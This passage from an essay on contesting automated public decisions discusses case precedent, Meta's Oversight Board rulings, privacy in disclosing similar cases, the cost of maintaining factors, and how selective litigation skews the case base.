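Her case isn't stable, so the agency should not treat it as settled. If she proved that she has to repay the money, the agency could no longer be forced to refuse her. If she then proved that the money doesn't arrive every month, the agency would be forced to pay. After that, other facts in her favour, such as having a child to support, could not affect the outcome, and the agency could stop asking about them. A list of the facts that still matter would be more useful to her than being told that her deposits were R76 too high.

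The method can't detect an error in a fact that everyone treats as known. If the agency has recorded the payments as monthly, the method won't look for contrary evidence unless somebody reopens the question. The web-shop tool also lets the police analyst correct factors, but a shop's owner would need access to the factors and a way to dispute them, which the tool does not by itself provide.

### The Oversight Board

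Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Under the Board's charter, its past decisions have "precedential value" and are "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar. This standard is looser than the result model or the reason model, because a later panel can depart from a persuasive decision. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on the post it reviewed, but for identical posts in a similar context, the company only has to consider whether doing the same is feasible.

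In January 2021, in one of its first rulings, Meta's Oversight Board considered an Instagram post from Brazil about the symptoms of breast cancer. An automated system had removed the post for nudity, although the company's policy allowed nudity to raise awareness of the disease. The company restored the post after the Board selected the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway, and recommended that the company tell users when automation had removed their posts and let them appeal to a human in some cases. Meta does not have to follow such recommendations.

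The Oversight Board publishes the facts and its reasons, so users can cite and distinguish its decisions much as litigants do. But it chooses which appeals to hear and can decide only a tiny fraction of them. It also issues "summary decisions" when Meta admits a mistake after the Board asks about a post. Users can't rely on these as precedent, even if their own post resembles one that Meta has admitted removing wrongly.

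### Privacy and upkeep

Showing people similar cases could expose the people in those cases. Even with the names removed, a neighbour could often recognise the person described, and an unusual combination of factors may identify someone in a large city. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the closest real cases with a different outcome could replace invented counterfactuals, but that they raise privacy concerns. An invented case is safer, but it shows only what the software would do, so the applicant can't use it to show that the agency has already treated somebody better.

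An independent body could search the records for her. Under the result model, one conflicting case is enough to establish an inconsistency, so the body could disclose the factors and outcome of that case and keep the rest secret. The procedure the Court of Justice described for other people's data is a possible basis for this. The search would have to be available in ordinary appeals, though, because few people will go to court over a phone contract or a grant of R370 a month.

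Keeping factors up to date would also be expensive, because laws change, new kinds of cases appear, and an office may have millions of decisions to describe. Huang and Grote acknowledge that case workers would add to the cost, and that people who understand a system may learn to manipulate it. An office can reduce the work by having language models propose factors and people check them only in disputed cases, but anyone looking for similar decisions would then have to rely on unchecked factors. It could also concentrate on landmarks, the cases whose outcomes no other case forces. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't afford to support people who contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate them. That is a fair answer for an office that automated to save money, but it is less convincing where the alternative is an overworked official who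 keeps no record of factors.

### Old mistakes and chosen cases

A system that follows its past decisions can also repeat its mistakes. Meta keeps banks of images, and its software automatically removes any post that matches one. One bank wrongly included a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. In its 2022 ruling on the case, the Oversight Board reported that 215 people had appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98 per cent had won. Even so, Meta left the image in the bank until the case reached the Board.

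Each successful appeal corrected one removal without correcting its cause. An office could avoid this by recording which decisions depend on an earlier one and reviewing them all if the earlier one is overturned. After several successful appeals on the same point, it should also review the factor or precedent behind the original decisions. If the office uses a language model that looks up past cases, it should remove or clearly mark the overturned ones, because their outcomes can influence the model even when they are wrong.

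The cases that reach a tribunal may also be a biased selection. In his 1974 article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the law professor Marc Galanter argued that organisations that are often in court can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight those likely to produce a favourable rule. A person with a single case usually cares only about its result. The grant agency could pay every appellant with a strong case just before the hearing, so that the tribunal ruled only on weak ones. The case base would fill up with refusals, and even if every refusal was correct, applicants would find few precedents to cite in their favour.

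Campaigners choose their cases too. In 2012 the city of St Paul, Minnesota, withdrew a housing case from the US Supreme Court shortly before the hearing. The city said winning could undermine civil rights enforcement, because the justices might have used the case to abolish an important type of discrimination claim. Choosing cases can also improve the law, for example when a group finds a clear example of an injustice that affects thousands of people who can't afford to sue.

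The formal models can't detect this kind of selection, because a case that settles leaves no ruling for them to use. The agency could be required to record its settlements with their factors and outcomes. These settlements would not bind the tribunal, but later applicants could cite them to show unequal treatment. The tribunal could also have the power to rule on an important question after the agency has paid, as the Oversight Board did in the breast cancer case. The tribunal could limit the influence of carefully chosen cases by giving narrow reasons for its rulings, although each ruling would then decide fewer later cases.
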